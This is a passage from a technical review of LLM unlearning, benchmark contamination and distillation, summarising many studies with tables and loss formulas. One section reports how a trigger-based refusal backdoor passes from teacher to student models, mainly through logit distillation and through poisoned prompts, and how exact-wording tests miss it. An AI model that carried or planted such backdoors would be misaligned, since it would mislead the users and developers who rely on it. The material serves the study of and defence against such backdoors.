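Language models show a similar but less sharp pattern. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made models unlearn sets of 50 Wikipedia passages and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model predicts a text less well. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on unrelated topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively, so it fell only slightly more on related topics than on unrelated ones. Gradient ascent was the harshest method they tried, and it has no retain term.

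Filling the retain set with close neighbors of the forget set may help, but the evidence on how much is mixed. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds that the retained examples closest to the forget set degrade the most, and samples them more often during unlearning. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), replacing a retain set of neighbors with general Wikipedia text lowered the score on neighboring knowledge only from 0.584 to 0.564 with one method and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another. The number of neighbors made a much bigger difference in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), which picks them from a pool of 200 examples. Utility was very low with 10 or 20 neighbors, reached 0.63 with a moderate number and dropped to 0.33 with 80.

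The damage can also depend on the prompt. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, which then scored 56.4% on MMLU, a four-option exam in many subjects. When they put a question about hazardous knowledge before each exam question, the score fell to 29.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The model could correctly name the pigment that makes plants green, but when the same question followed a preface that mentioned biosecurity, it wrote "This is a saaaa".

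Ling and colleagues blame the random direction in which RMU pushes activations. Their method instead moves activations on forget text towards nearby activations from retain text, which later layers can still process. With this method, the exam score was 56.6% without the extra question and 43.0% with it. That is much better, but the extra question still lowered the score on harmless questions by 13.6 points.

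### Doing without a retain set

SHRED edits the model's predictions only at the least probable tokens of each forget text and uses the rest of that text to preserve what the model should retain. By default, Hu and colleagues edit half of the positions (the forget positions). They skip the opening of each text, where probabilities are low only because the model has little context.

Suppose the next word in a memorized birth date is "June", and the model gives "June" a probability of 0.90, "August" 0.06 and "March" 0.04. SHRED deletes "June" from the target and rescales the rest, so "August" gets 0.6 and "March" 0.4. The unedited positions, which hold phrases like "was born on", keep the model's grammar and general phrasing stable while its predictions for names and dates change. To remove paraphrases too, a second version also deletes the model's other top candidates at each forget position.

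The fraction of forget positions controls the trade-off between forgetting and utility. At 10%, the model kept most of its utility but forgot little. The best results came at 50% to 75%. At 100%, no positions are left to anchor the model, and the trade-off was worse. That setting is close to UNDIAL, an earlier method that lowers the memorized token's score at every position and trains the model to match the result.

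An anchor made of forget texts contains nothing about the other authors, and the model lost some of its knowledge of them. On TOFU, the average probability of the right answer about retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74, compared with 0.99 in the clean reference and 0.89 with GradDiff, which uses a retain set. Scores rose from 0.07 to 0.25 on real authors and from 0.02 to 0.11 on world facts. Hu and colleagues think that fine-tuning on invented authors had crowded out this knowledge and that unlearning brought some of it back. The combined utility score was 0.66, above the clean reference's 0.61, despite the substantial loss on retained authors, the forget set's nearest neighbors.

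SHRED did well in a relearning test, in which Hu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 40 of the 400 forget questions. The average probability of the forgotten answers rose by 0.15 after SHRED, 0.47 after NPO and 0.67 after RMU. It rose by 0.05 in the clean reference, so SHRED probably left some of the knowledge in the weights, but far less than the other two methods. However, SHRED can only remove what the forget texts contain. Hu and colleagues note that the method has no token to demote if a hazardous concept never appears in those texts.

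### Deciding which texts to forget

People who ask for a model to forget something often name the thing itself rather than the documents that contain it. A songwriter might ask a company to stop its model from reciting a song, and the company must then find the texts from which the model learned the lyrics. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this task, CleanSlate, from 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. They found that lyrics spread widely, with words from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appearing in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. Elsewhere, they found its lyrics in a Python file and a restaurant review.

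CleanSlate counts a passage as extractable if a model, given 100 characters of a work, assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact 100 characters that follow. Each request names 50 works. Jha and colleagues built some forget sets with BM25, a standard keyword search, and others from the exact passages used in the test, which no real developer would have. The table gives averages for three models of seven to eight billion weights.

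| Forget set | Method | Drop in extractable passages, requested works | Drop, other works | Change in general ability (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Exact passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Exact passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
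| Exact passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

No combination suppressed only the requested passages. Even with the exact passages, SimNPO suppressed 99.4% of the requested passages and 86.3% of the others, averaged over six models. Jha and colleagues suspect that songs and books share so much language that suppressing one affects the rest. The retain set may be another cause, because every run used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that contains little resembling a chorus. Testing a retain set of other songs would help separate the two explanations, but they didn't try one.

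The table is weaker evidence of which method is best, because the methods ran with different settings. SimNPO ran for one pass over the data with a forget weight of 0.125 and a retain weight of 1, while UNDIAL and RMU ran for two passes with equal weights. Those settings may explain some of SimNPO's weak forgetting with the keyword search.

Adding extra texts to the forget set as a precaution can also harm the model. *Confess What You Know* (2026) examines forget sets that mix memorized texts with texts the model never trained on. Under gradient ascent, the unfamiliar texts caused most of the damage to retained knowledge, although unlearning them removed nothing.

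Flaws in the wording of forget texts matter much less than the choice of texts. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) damaged the forget texts in several ways before using RMU to remove hazardous biology knowledge. Unlearning with intact texts cut accuracy on hazardous questions from 63.9% to 32.3%. Accuracy fell to 33.8% when they masked a random 30% of the tokens, and to 31.4% when a language model had rewritten the texts. Forgetting was noticeably worse when they masked more than 30% of the tokens or used watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in generated text) strong enough to garble the writing.

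Wang and colleagues attribute this robustness to the key terms, most of which survive masking and rewriting. Unlearning on those terms alone worked about as well as using the full text, which supports SHRED's focus on the most informative tokens. But in their test with NPO on the MUSE books, the model scored 57.2 on the books to keep when the original forget texts were used and 50.7 with rewritten ones. A forget set that removes the target knowledge equally well may therefore still do more damage to the knowledge the model should keep.

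### Using a forgotten fact from the prompt

A model that has never encountered an invented author can still answer a question about that author if the prompt contains the answer, but unlearned models often can't. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) tested this on TOFU's 5% task by putting the relevant fact in the prompt and having a language model grade the answers from 0 to 1. With Gemma-2B, NPO scored 0.81, UNDIAL 0.82 and RMU 0.00. The RMU model answered one such prompt with "denden'den'dendenden".

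Peng and colleagues repair this with a third term in the loss:

λ_c × average of KL(p_model ‖ p_original)

They compute it on forget questions whose prompts include the answer, where p_original is the model's prediction before unlearning. These questions are in effect a second retain set for prompts that mention forgotten subjects. Scores with the fact in the prompt rose to 0.98 for NPO and UNDIAL and 0.99 for RMU. Without the fact in the prompt, RMU's score rose only from 0.00 to 0.01, but NPO's rose from 0.19 to 0.25, so NPO forgot slightly less.

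### What a student would copy

None of these experiments trains a separate student on the unlearned model, so I am inferring the effects on distillation. The distillation loss rewards a student for matching its teacher whether or not the teacher is right. If a teacher produces gibberish whenever a prompt mentions biosecurity, logit distillation on such prompts trains the student to do the same, and a fresh student has no earlier knowledge to counteract this. With sequence distillation, the developer could filter out the gibberish before training, but fluent wrong answers about a forgotten author's neighbors would be much harder to catch.

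The damage the student inherits should depend on the text used for distillation. If that text comes only from the retain set, the teacher's outputs are probably close to those of a clean model, and the student might never train on damaged ones. But it would also learn little about subjects that the retain set leaves out. A wider range of text would teach it more, including the teacher's mistakes on text similar to the forget set. A developer can look for those mistakes before distilling by testing the teacher on new questions close to the forget set, with and without forgotten material in the prompt.

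## Teachers trained on test questions: what students inherit and what unlearning removes

To find out how much contamination reaches a student, experimenters often train the teacher on benchmark questions instead of invented biographies. The leak is then easy to measure because it raises the student's benchmark score. These studies disagree about the size of the effect, partly because they use very different students and compare them with different baselines.

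### Data laundering

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, likened the process to money laundering, in which criminals pass illegal income through ordinary businesses. They trained a teacher on the 198 hard science questions in GPQA Diamond and their answers. They then distilled it into a student using 20,000 medical exam questions from MedMCQA, and tested the student on GPQA.

The highest-scoring student was a two-layer version of BERT, a small language model from 2018 that usually has twelve layers. Trained on medical questions in the ordinary way, it scored 25.76% on GPQA, about the same as guessing. As the student of a contaminated two-layer BERT, it averaged 73.94% over three runs, and one run reached 74.75%. OpenAI's o1, a far larger model built for reasoning, scored 77.30%. A two-layer BERT can't work out the answers to graduate-level physics questions, so nearly all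 of its gain must come from answers the teacher had memorized.

The student's loss mixes two terms:

L_student = (1 − α) L_hard + α L_soft

L_hard is the ordinary loss on the correct answers to the medical questions. L_soft measures the distance between the student's outputs and the teacher's, either as a KL divergence or as the squared difference between their logits. When α = 0, the student trains without the teacher's outputs. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two-layer students on GPQA.

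| α | BERT, squared difference | BERT, KL | GPT-2, squared difference | GPT-2, KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25.76 | 25.76 | 26.78 | 27.29 |
| 0.1 | 48.48 | 32.32 | 30.81 | 30.30 |
| 0.5 | 68.18 | 56.57 | 41.41 | 36.87 |
| 1 | 74.75 | 71.72 | 39.90 | 39.39 |

Even at α = 0.1, where the correct medical answers carry nine tenths of the weight, the BERT student trained with the squared-difference loss answered almost half of the GPQA questions correctly. The leak also persisted when each student became the teacher of the next. Over five generations, accuracy with α = 1 fell only from 74.75% to 72.22%. With α = 0.6 it fell from 70.71% to 54.04%, probably because the medical answers moved each generation a little further from the original teacher.

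Medical knowledge explains little of this. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji replaced the answer choices in MedMCQA with random characters, and the student still scored 56.57%. When they replaced the questions too, it scored 48.99%. A student that matches its teacher on thousands of arbitrary inputs presumably computes nearly the same function, including the memorized answers. Other traits also transfer through unrelated text. In the most extreme version, every question and answer was the letter "a" repeated, and accuracy was 28.65%. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji count this as above chance, but it isn't evidence of a leak, because the score from random guessing on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points.

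Other students inherited much less. Relative to the same architecture without contamination, the BERT student kept 69% of its teacher's gain and the two-layer GPT-2 only 22%. Llama-3.2-3B scored 39.39%, 14 points above guessing, after distillation from a teacher of its own size that had scored 100%. However, the study did not include a Llama student distilled from a clean teacher, and such a student might also score above guessing.

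### How large the leak usually is

Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, ran a similar test on eight classification benchmarks and came close to the opposite conclusion. Training a model directly on the test data made its score much higher. Students of contaminated teachers always gained less, and their gain was statistically significant on only two benchmarks. They conclude that distillation can itself serve as a decontamination technique.

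Papernotes' *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, a machine-written summary of the paper, describes two BERT teachers, one trained on the normal training set and the other on a version in which test examples had replaced an equal number of training examples. Both then taught DistilBERT, a smaller pretrained model, using only the normal training set. On a tweet sentiment benchmark, direct training on the test data added 25.66 points and distillation from the contaminated teacher added 3.25. These figures need some caution because the summary marks five of the eight student gains as significant, while the paper's abstract reports two.

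According to the same summary, Luo and colleagues object that the two-layer BERT in the earlier study was a pretrained model with most of its layers removed, which left it performing near chance. The rise from 26% to 74% is too large to be noise, but a student that starts with almost no knowledge may copy its teacher more completely than a properly pretrained one, so the 74% is a poor guide to ordinary distillation.

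Luo and colleagues compared the effects of direct training and of a contaminated teacher example by example, and found only a weak correlation. The examples on which direct training helps a model most are often not the ones on which a contaminated teacher helps its student most, so the teacher doesn't simply pass on a weaker version of the effect of direct training.

The size of the leak seems to depend on how much the training data differs from the test data, which would make the two studies compatible. Luo and colleagues took two benchmarks where the leak had been negligible and found that it became more significant as they made the training data less similar to the test data. A likely reason is that a training set close to the test set already teaches the student most of what it needs, so a contaminated teacher can add little. The medical questions and GPQA are an extreme case, since ordinary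 training on the medical questions left BERT at chance and every point above that came from the teacher.

In *Data Laundering*, a wider gap between the training text and the test questions did not always produce a larger leak. The two-layer BERT learned from MedMCQA and, separately, from RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions that has less in common with GPQA. By one measure of similarity, 47 pairs of MedMCQA and GPQA questions were close to each other, compared with only 2 pairs for RACE. Yet the student scored lower on GPQA with RACE (69.16%) than with MedMCQA (73.94%). On a second benchmark, MMLU-Redux, the scores were 47.14% and 62.31%. Text far from the test questions may make the student more dependent on its teacher, but also give it less information about how the teacher behaves on anything resembling those questions.

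Luo and colleagues' conclusion concerns average accuracy on classification tasks, so it offers only limited reassurance to a developer who wants to remove private data. A student model that had learned one patient's record out of ten thousand would show no measurable gain in that average.

### Four channels and a clean teacher

The 2026 study by Mansurov and colleagues used Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, which are closer than BERT and GPT-2 to the models developers distil today. Each family had one student of the teacher's size and one smaller student. The teachers trained on multiple-choice questions and learned to answer with a single letter. Each then produced two kinds of text: continuations of number sequences, and answers to 3,000 general questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions written by people. The students either trained on the text itself (sequence distillation) or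 matched the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position (logit distillation). The two kinds of text and two distillation methods give four channels, none of which contains any benchmark questions.

The table gives the average change over the four students, in percentage points, relative to each student before distillation. The last column concerns a refusal backdoor, discussed below.

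| Channel | GPQA | ARC-Challenge | Refusals with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers, sequence | +3.17 | +2.35 | +0.37 |
| Numbers, logit | +1.90 | +1.92 | +4.25 |
| Dolly, sequence | +4.81 | +3.16 | +0.37 |
| Dolly, logit | +4.81 | +2.50 | +56.75 |

On the two benchmarks, logit distillation passed on no more contamination than sequence distillation did, although it exposes the student to far more of the teacher's distribution. The students also gained much less than their teachers. Training on GPQA raised the Qwen teacher from 24.20% to 56.57%, while its students gained between 2 and 6 points. Most of the contamination did not reach the students, which is closer to Luo and colleagues' result than to the 74% for the two-layer BERT.

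These averages also include the effect of distillation itself. To separate that effect, Mansurov and colleagues repeated all four channels for the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, with a clean teacher, the same Qwen3-1.7B model before its benchmark training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the student scores 50.00% before distillation. After sequence distillation on Dolly text from the benchmark-trained teacher, it scores 57.25%, an apparent gain of 7.25 points. With the clean teacher it scores 49.23%, so distillation alone lowers its score by 0.77 points. The teacher's benchmark training therefore accounts for 57.25 − 49.23 = 8.02 points, slightly more than the apparent gain.

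The next table repeats this subtraction for every channel and converts each difference into a number of questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions and the ARC-Challenge test set has 1,172.

| Benchmark and channel | Student of clean teacher | Student of benchmark-trained teacher | Difference (points) | Difference (questions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA, numbers, sequence | 28.28% | 29.80% | 1.52 | 3 |
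| GPQA, numbers, logit | 28.28% | 29.29% | 1.01 | 2 |
| GPQA, Dolly, sequence | 26.26% | 31.31% | 5.05 | 10 |
| GPQA, Dolly, logit | 25.76% | 29.80% | 4.04 | 8 |
| ARC, numbers, sequence | 47.44% | 56.31% | 8.87 | 104 |
| ARC, numbers, logit | 51.96% | 55.46% | 3.50 | 41 |
| ARC, Dolly, sequence | 49.23% | 57.25% | 8.02 | 94 |
| ARC, Dolly, logit | 48.98% | 56.66% | 7.68 | 90 |

With 198 questions and scores near 30%, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points, or 9 questions. The true error is probably somewhat smaller, because both students answer the same questions. But each result comes from a single training run, and another run could easily change a few answers. A difference of two or three questions is no evidence of a leak, and a difference of eight or ten is suggestive at best, although all four differences point in the same direction.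 On ARC the standard error is about 2 points, so three of the four differences are far too large to be explained by the chance choice of questions.

However, the ARC teachers trained only on the 1,119 questions of the training split, so the ARC result isn't a leak of test answers. Their students inherited task knowledge, which distillation is usually meant to pass on. That knowledge might be school science or just practice at choosing a letter. The GPQA teachers did train on the test questions, because all 198 Diamond questions belong to the larger set of 448 that Mansurov and colleagues used. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that distillation transfers legitimate knowledge, but weak evidence that it transfers memorized answers.

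Even on GPQA, some of the gain may come from practice with the multiple-choice format rather than memorized answers, because the clean teacher had no extra training on multiple-choice questions of any kind. A teacher trained on other questions in the same style would be a better control.

The Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC. Mansurov and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, since Gemma-4B already scored 89.42% before distillation, but a simpler explanation is that the Gemma teacher had no improvement to pass on. Training on ARC left it at 88.57%, slightly below where it began. The smaller Gemma student started at 77.82%, with plenty of room to improve, yet its score changed by less than a point in every channel.

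### Backdoors depend more on the channel

Mansurov and colleagues also used the four channels to test a backdoor, which makes a model behave abnormally when the prompt contains a trigger chosen by an attacker. Their teachers refused almost every request that contained the trigger and answered most others normally. After sequence distillation, students refused 1.72% of triggered requests, averaged over four triggers. The original models refused 2.19%, so the backdoor did not transfer. After logit distillation, the average was 20.47%, and the highest rate was 85.5%, for a student distilled with Dolly text.

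Their explanation is that a backdoor changes the teacher's behavior only when the trigger is present, so its responses to ordinary prompts show almost no sign of the backdoor. The full probabilities can still contain small shifts that rarely affect which token the teacher picks. Benchmark training seems to alter a teacher more broadly, so even sampled text carries some of the effect. The results fit this account, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. If it's right, the safer way to distill a decontaminated teacher depends on what unlearning leaves behind. Sequence distillation might filter out a narrow trace that almost never affects the teacher's text, but not a broad one.

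A student can also pick up a backdoor from the distillation prompts. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained some students without a teacher, using data in which 5% of prompts contained a trigger. In two of three model families, these students learned the backdoor almost as well as those with a backdoored teacher when the trigger came at the end of the prompt.

Measuring only exact wording can miss what a student inherits. When Mansurov and colleagues counted only exact copies of the teacher's refusal sentence, every student scored 0%, including one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests, because students refused in their own words. Tests for benchmark contamination may have the same weakness. A common one gives a model the beginning of a test question and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites an earlier finding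 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in one mathematics benchmark from their first 60%. Two models that developers built from the same family by training on another model's reasoning could complete at most 3.4%. *How Much Is Left Matters* raises the possibility that these models lost the wording but kept the advantage of having seen the problems, though its data do not prove this. The contamination in this case was in the student's starting weights, but the test would have the same weakness if it came from the teacher.

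### Removing test questions from the teacher

None of these studies tries to clean the teacher, but Sun and colleagues do in the experiment described at the start. They trained one set of models on half of a benchmark and a set of clean reference models on the other half. Both sets also trained on the same 110,000 unrelated examples. Because the clean models trained on questions of the same kind, this comparison avoids the problem with the clean teacher in the GPQA experiment.

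The inflation is the contaminated model's accuracy on the planted questions minus the clean model's. After a remedy, Sun and colleagues report the residual contamination, a measure they take from *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026):

residual contamination = |accuracy of decontaminated model − accuracy of clean model|

Their method, uncertainty-based decontamination, doesn't require a clean model or a list of the questions the contaminated model trained on. It does require five versions of the contaminated model, trained with different random starting points and data orders. Memorization depends heavily on when a question appears in training, so all five versions should be confident of the right answer to an easy question, but their confidence should vary on a hard question that was memorized.

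For each question, the method takes the probabilities that the five models give to the right answer and computes their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies the right answer's probability by

c = 1 − 2σ

and scales up the wrong answers in proportion, so that the total is still one. Suppose four models give the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.4. The mean is 0.8 and σ is 0.2, so c is 0.6. For a model that said 0.9, the corrected probability is 0.54, and the wrong answers now share 0.46 instead of 0.10. If all five models had said 0.9, σ would be zero and nothing would change.

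Sun and colleagues could check this estimate because they had clean models. Among questions where the contaminated model gave the right answer a probability above 0.5, the spread between the five models had a correlation above 0.8 with how much contamination had inflated that probability. For the contaminated model's own confidence, the correlation hardly exceeded 0.4.

There are two ways to use the corrected probabilities. Debiasing simply reports them in place of the model's own. It leaves the weights alone and works only on questions whose right answer is known, so it can correct a benchmark score but can't clean a teacher. Unlearning trains the model to produce the corrected probabilities itself:

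L = −average over the benchmark of Σ p_corrected(y) × log p_model(y)

where the sum runs over the answer options y. Like SHRED, this trains a model to match an edited version of its own predictions and needs no separate retain set. The questions on which the five models agree have unedited targets, so they help to hold the model in place.

The table shows how unlearning affected two models on the benchmarks MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and MATH-MCQA, which has multiple-choice mathematics problems. All figures are percentage points.

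| Model and benchmark | Inflation before | Residual contamination | Change on planted questions | Change on other questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU-Pro | 17.2 | 8.7 | −8.5 | −8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro | 24.6 | 12.7 | −11.9 | −8.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-MCQA | 22.1 | 10.0 | −12.1 | −6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-MCQA | 19.8 | 9.8 | −10.0 | −7.0 |

Unlearning removed about half of the inflation in every setting, but accuracy also fell by 7 to 9 points on the half of the benchmark that the contaminated model had never trained on. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, accuracy on that half fell from 42.2% to 33.3%, slightly more than on the planted questions. This model scored 18.4 points higher on the planted half than on the other half before unlearning, and 18.8 points higher afterwards. Judged by accuracy alone, unlearning made the model worse at the whole benchmark without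 reducing its advantage on the planted questions. In the other three settings, that advantage shrank by 3 to 5 points.

The correction itself seems to be at fault. Debiasing can alter a prediction only where σ is above zero, and Sun and colleagues expect σ to be near zero for questions that the models never trained on. Yet debiasing cut Llama's accuracy on the other half of MMLU-Pro from 42.2% to 30.0%. The five models must therefore disagree about many questions that none of them had memorized, probably because they were unsure, and the method then penalizes answers that the model got right without memorizing them.

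A threshold reduces this damage for debiasing but leaves more contamination in place. When Sun and colleagues applied the correction only where the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.5, accuracy on the other half was 36.4%, but residual contamination rose from 0.3 to 8.3 points. The threshold made little difference to unlearning in three of the four settings. In the fourth, Qwen on MATH-MCQA, it lowered residual contamination from 9.8 to 7.2 points without further reducing accuracy on the other questions.

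### Question by question

Sun and colleagues also measure a model's distance from the clean model in two ways, each averaged over the planted questions. The first is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the answer options, and the second is the absolute difference between their probabilities for the right answer.

| Model and benchmark | KL before | KL after unlearning | Right-answer gap before | Right-answer gap after unlearning |
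| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU-Pro | 0.841 | 0.518 | 0.231 | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro | 1.378 | 0.615 | 0.287 | 0.190 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-MCQA | 1.031 | 0.365 | 0.266 | 0.195 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-MCQA | 1.001 | 0.494 | 0.269 | 0.218 |

By these measures, unlearning brought the model closer to a clean one. The KL divergence fell by 38% to 65%, and the gap on the right answer by 19% to 34%. Much of the improvement in KL may come from the model becoming less overconfident, because KL penalizes overconfidence heavily. Even a clean model would not reach a distance of zero, because the reference is the average of five clean models and any single one would differ from it somewhat.

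The distances are most useful for identifying remedies that improve a model's score without bringing its predictions closer to the clean model's. Sun and colleagues reworded the planted questions, shuffled the answer options and averaged the model's predictions over several versions. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, this cut residual contamination to 8.4 points, about as much as unlearning did, and lowered the score on the other questions by less than a point. But the KL divergence rose from 0.841 to 0.958, so the model's predictions moved further from the clean model's while its score moved closer. Rewording also can't decontaminate the teacher, because it changes only the test.

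They also tested the method from *When Benchmarks Leak*, which corrects a contaminated model at run time with the help of a reference model. It brought Llama's accuracy on the planted MMLU-Pro questions within 0.7 points of the clean model's, but accuracy on the other half of the benchmark fell from 42.2% to 32.0%. *When Benchmarks Leak* reports minimal damage to other abilities, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. That study planted questions from MMLU and looked for damage on TruthfulQA, an unrelated set of questions about common misconceptions, and vice versa. Sun and colleagues looked at unplanted questions from the same benchmark, where harm is more likely, just as deleting photos of couches mostly harmed the recognition of other couches.

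*SALAD* (2025) applies several of the objectives from the TOFU experiments to models that write chip-design code. The experimenters mixed each of two benchmarks, VerilogEval and RTLLM, with ordinary retain data, trained models on the mixtures and then used unlearning to remove the benchmark. RMU and SimNPO gave the best balance between removal and preserved ability. Stronger unlearning removed more contamination but risked degrading the model.

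*SALAD* also tested models on the benchmark they had not trained on. After unlearning RTLLM, some models solved more VerilogEval problems than the clean model on the first attempt, but fewer when allowed five or ten attempts. This pattern suggests that the models had become too fixed on a few answers, and *SALAD* names overfitting to residual contamination as a possible cause. A developer who checked only first attempts might have mistaken the higher score for an improvement.

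### What a joined experiment would measure

Some of these studies distil a contaminated teacher and others test unlearning, but none trains a student from a teacher after unlearning. They therefore don't show how much of the remaining contamination a student would inherit, or whether it would also inherit the damage caused by unlearning.

Sun and colleagues' models would be a good starting point for finding out, because they already include contaminated, decontaminated and clean versions of the same teacher. An experimenter could distil each of them into an identical student, using general text such as the Dolly questions, and compare the students' accuracy on the planted questions:

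leak without unlearning = student of contaminated teacher − student of clean teacher

leak after unlearning = student of decontaminated teacher − student of clean teacher

The clean models trained on the other half of the benchmark, so their students might have an advantage on that half. This makes it unsuitable for measuring damage, so the experimenter would need to set aside a third portion of the questions on which no teacher trains.

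The leaks could be hard to detect. In the Dolly channels, the smallest Qwen student gained 4 or 5 points on GPQA over the clean control, about 15% of the 32 points its teacher had gained. If the same share applied to Llama on MMLU-Pro, the teacher's inflation of 17.2 points would raise the student's score by 2.6 points, and the residual 8.7 points would raise it by 1.3. Half of MMLU-Pro is about 6,000 questions, which gives the difference between two students a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, so a single run could barely distinguish the two leaks. On GPQA, 1.3 points is fewer than three questions, so the experiment would need a large benchmark and several training runs for each student.

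The share might also change after unlearning. If unlearning only suppresses the planted answers, they could behave more like a backdoor and pass to students mainly through logit distillation, so the experimenter should test both logit and sequence distillation. A relearning test on the students would also help, because a student might inherit enough to relearn the planted answers quickly without scoring any higher at first.

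Finally, an experiment that combined unlearning with distillation would show whether unlearning does more good than harm when distillation already filters out most of the contamination. In the example above, unlearning removes 1.3 points of undeserved score from the student, but the teacher loses 8.9 points on questions it had never trained on. If the student inherits even a quarter of that loss, about 2.2 points, it loses more in real ability than in undeserved score. A developer who only wants an accurate benchmark score might then do better to distil the contaminated teacher as it is. Someone removing private records or dangerous knowledge wouldn't have that option, because even a small leak can do harm.

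## Unlearning a teacher and distilling it into a fresh student

Lee and colleagues unlearned an ability in a teacher, distilled the teacher into a fresh student (one that starts from random weights), and then tried to bring the ability back. The student relearned it much more slowly than the teacher did. The forget data was part of the teachers' pretraining data, so the experiment doesn't test planting.

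### Two abilities to remove

The experiments use two kinds of small model, both scaled down from Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Lee and colleagues pretrained every model from scratch, which let them train a clean reference model for each kind.

The language models have about 100 million weights. The contaminated model was trained on two billion tokens of web text, half English and half Korean, and the clean reference was trained only on the English half. The goal of unlearning is to remove the contaminated model's Korean ability while retaining its English ability.

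The arithmetic models have about 300 million weights and trained on roughly 100 million tokens. A quarter of the contaminated model's training mixture was arithmetic and the rest was English text. The arithmetic came from a million generated problems, some written as equations ("36 / 9 = 4") and others as short stories about marbles or cookies. Unlearning should remove multiplication and division, which use integers up to 20 and leave no remainders, while retaining addition and subtraction, which use integers up to 50. For the clean reference, Lee and colleagues replaced the multiplication and division problems with more English. Arithmetic then made up an eighth of the mixture, so the clean model probably trained on about as much addition and subtraction as the contaminated one.

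Their relearning test is severe. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, on about eight million tokens of Korean or about two million tokens of multiplication, division and English. Every five steps, they measure the forgotten ability and record the best result any of the ten runs has reached at that point. Even the clean arithmetic model, which had no earlier training on multiplication or division, got to about 50% accuracy this way. One reason may be that integers up to 20 have only 400 possible products, few enough to memorize. An unlearned model could therefore recover half of its old ability in this test without having kept any of it.

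### Same outputs, different weights

Before testing any real unlearning method, Lee and colleagues tested an ideal one, which makes the model's predictions the same as a clean model's. They wanted to know whether this would remove the ability.

Two students learned to copy the clean model's probabilities through logit distillation on text that included both retain and forget data. One student started from the contaminated model's weights and the other from random weights. The distillation loss approached zero for both students in the language and arithmetic settings. A test that measures only outputs, such as TOFU's forget quality, should show very little difference between either student and the clean model.

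In the relearning test, the student that started from contaminated weights quickly recovered the forgotten ability at every learning rate. The fresh student relearned slowly, at nearly the same pace as the clean model. Both students had the same teacher and ended with almost the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights.

The distillation loss itself helps to explain this. For each token in the vocabulary, the gradient of the forward KL divergence on the student's logit is

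gradient = p_student − p_teacher

Suppose the contaminated student gives the right Korean token a probability of 0.6 and the clean teacher gives it 0.00001. The gradient on that token's logit is about 0.6, so training pushes the logit down. When the student's probability reaches 0.00001, the gradient is zero and no longer changes the weights, regardless of what else they can still compute. The easiest way to reach that point may be a small change late in the network that blocks Korean predictions but leaves the earlier layers that process Korean words and grammar mostly intact. Relearning then only has to undo the block. The fresh student starts without layers that process Korean, and it doesn't need to develop them because the predictions it copies come from a model that can't read Korean.

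This is a problem for any unlearning method that trains only on outputs, since even copying a clean model was not enough. However, the result may apply less to facts added by fine-tuning. SHRED also trains only on outputs, yet it did well in the relearning test on TOFU's authors. Korean, by contrast, made up half of the language model's training data.

### Unlearn-and-Distill

The fresh student in the matching experiment had a clean teacher, which is exactly what a developer lacks. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with an unlearned teacher and called the procedure Unlearn-and-Distill:

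1. Take the contaminated model and apply GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU, using examples of the forget and retain data. Try eight learning rates and keep the model with the best balance between forgetting and retention.
2. Create a student with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Distil the unlearned teacher into the student by minimizing the forward KL divergence. Use the text on which the teacher was pretrained, and as many training updates as pretraining took.
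4. Run the relearning test on the unlearned teacher, the student and the clean reference.

The distillation text still includes all the Korean or multiplication problems, because nobody has labelled or removed them. The student processes this text as context, but the teacher supplies every target. After the first half of a Korean sentence, the student learns to predict whatever the unlearned teacher predicts rather than the actual next word.

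That only works if the student trains on the distillation loss alone. If the developer added the ordinary next-token loss, the student would learn Korean from the text itself, however well its teacher had forgotten it. The developer would have to drop that loss or remove the forget data from the text. Lee and colleagues tested only logit distillation, so their results don't cover students that train on text written by an unlearned teacher.

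This work includes five of the six models needed for a full test. One of them, the student of a clean teacher, comes from the matching experiment. The missing model is the student of the contaminated teacher. It would almost certainly have learned Korean, because half of its distillation text would have been in Korean and its teacher was fluent enough to predict that text.

### What the unlearned teachers knew

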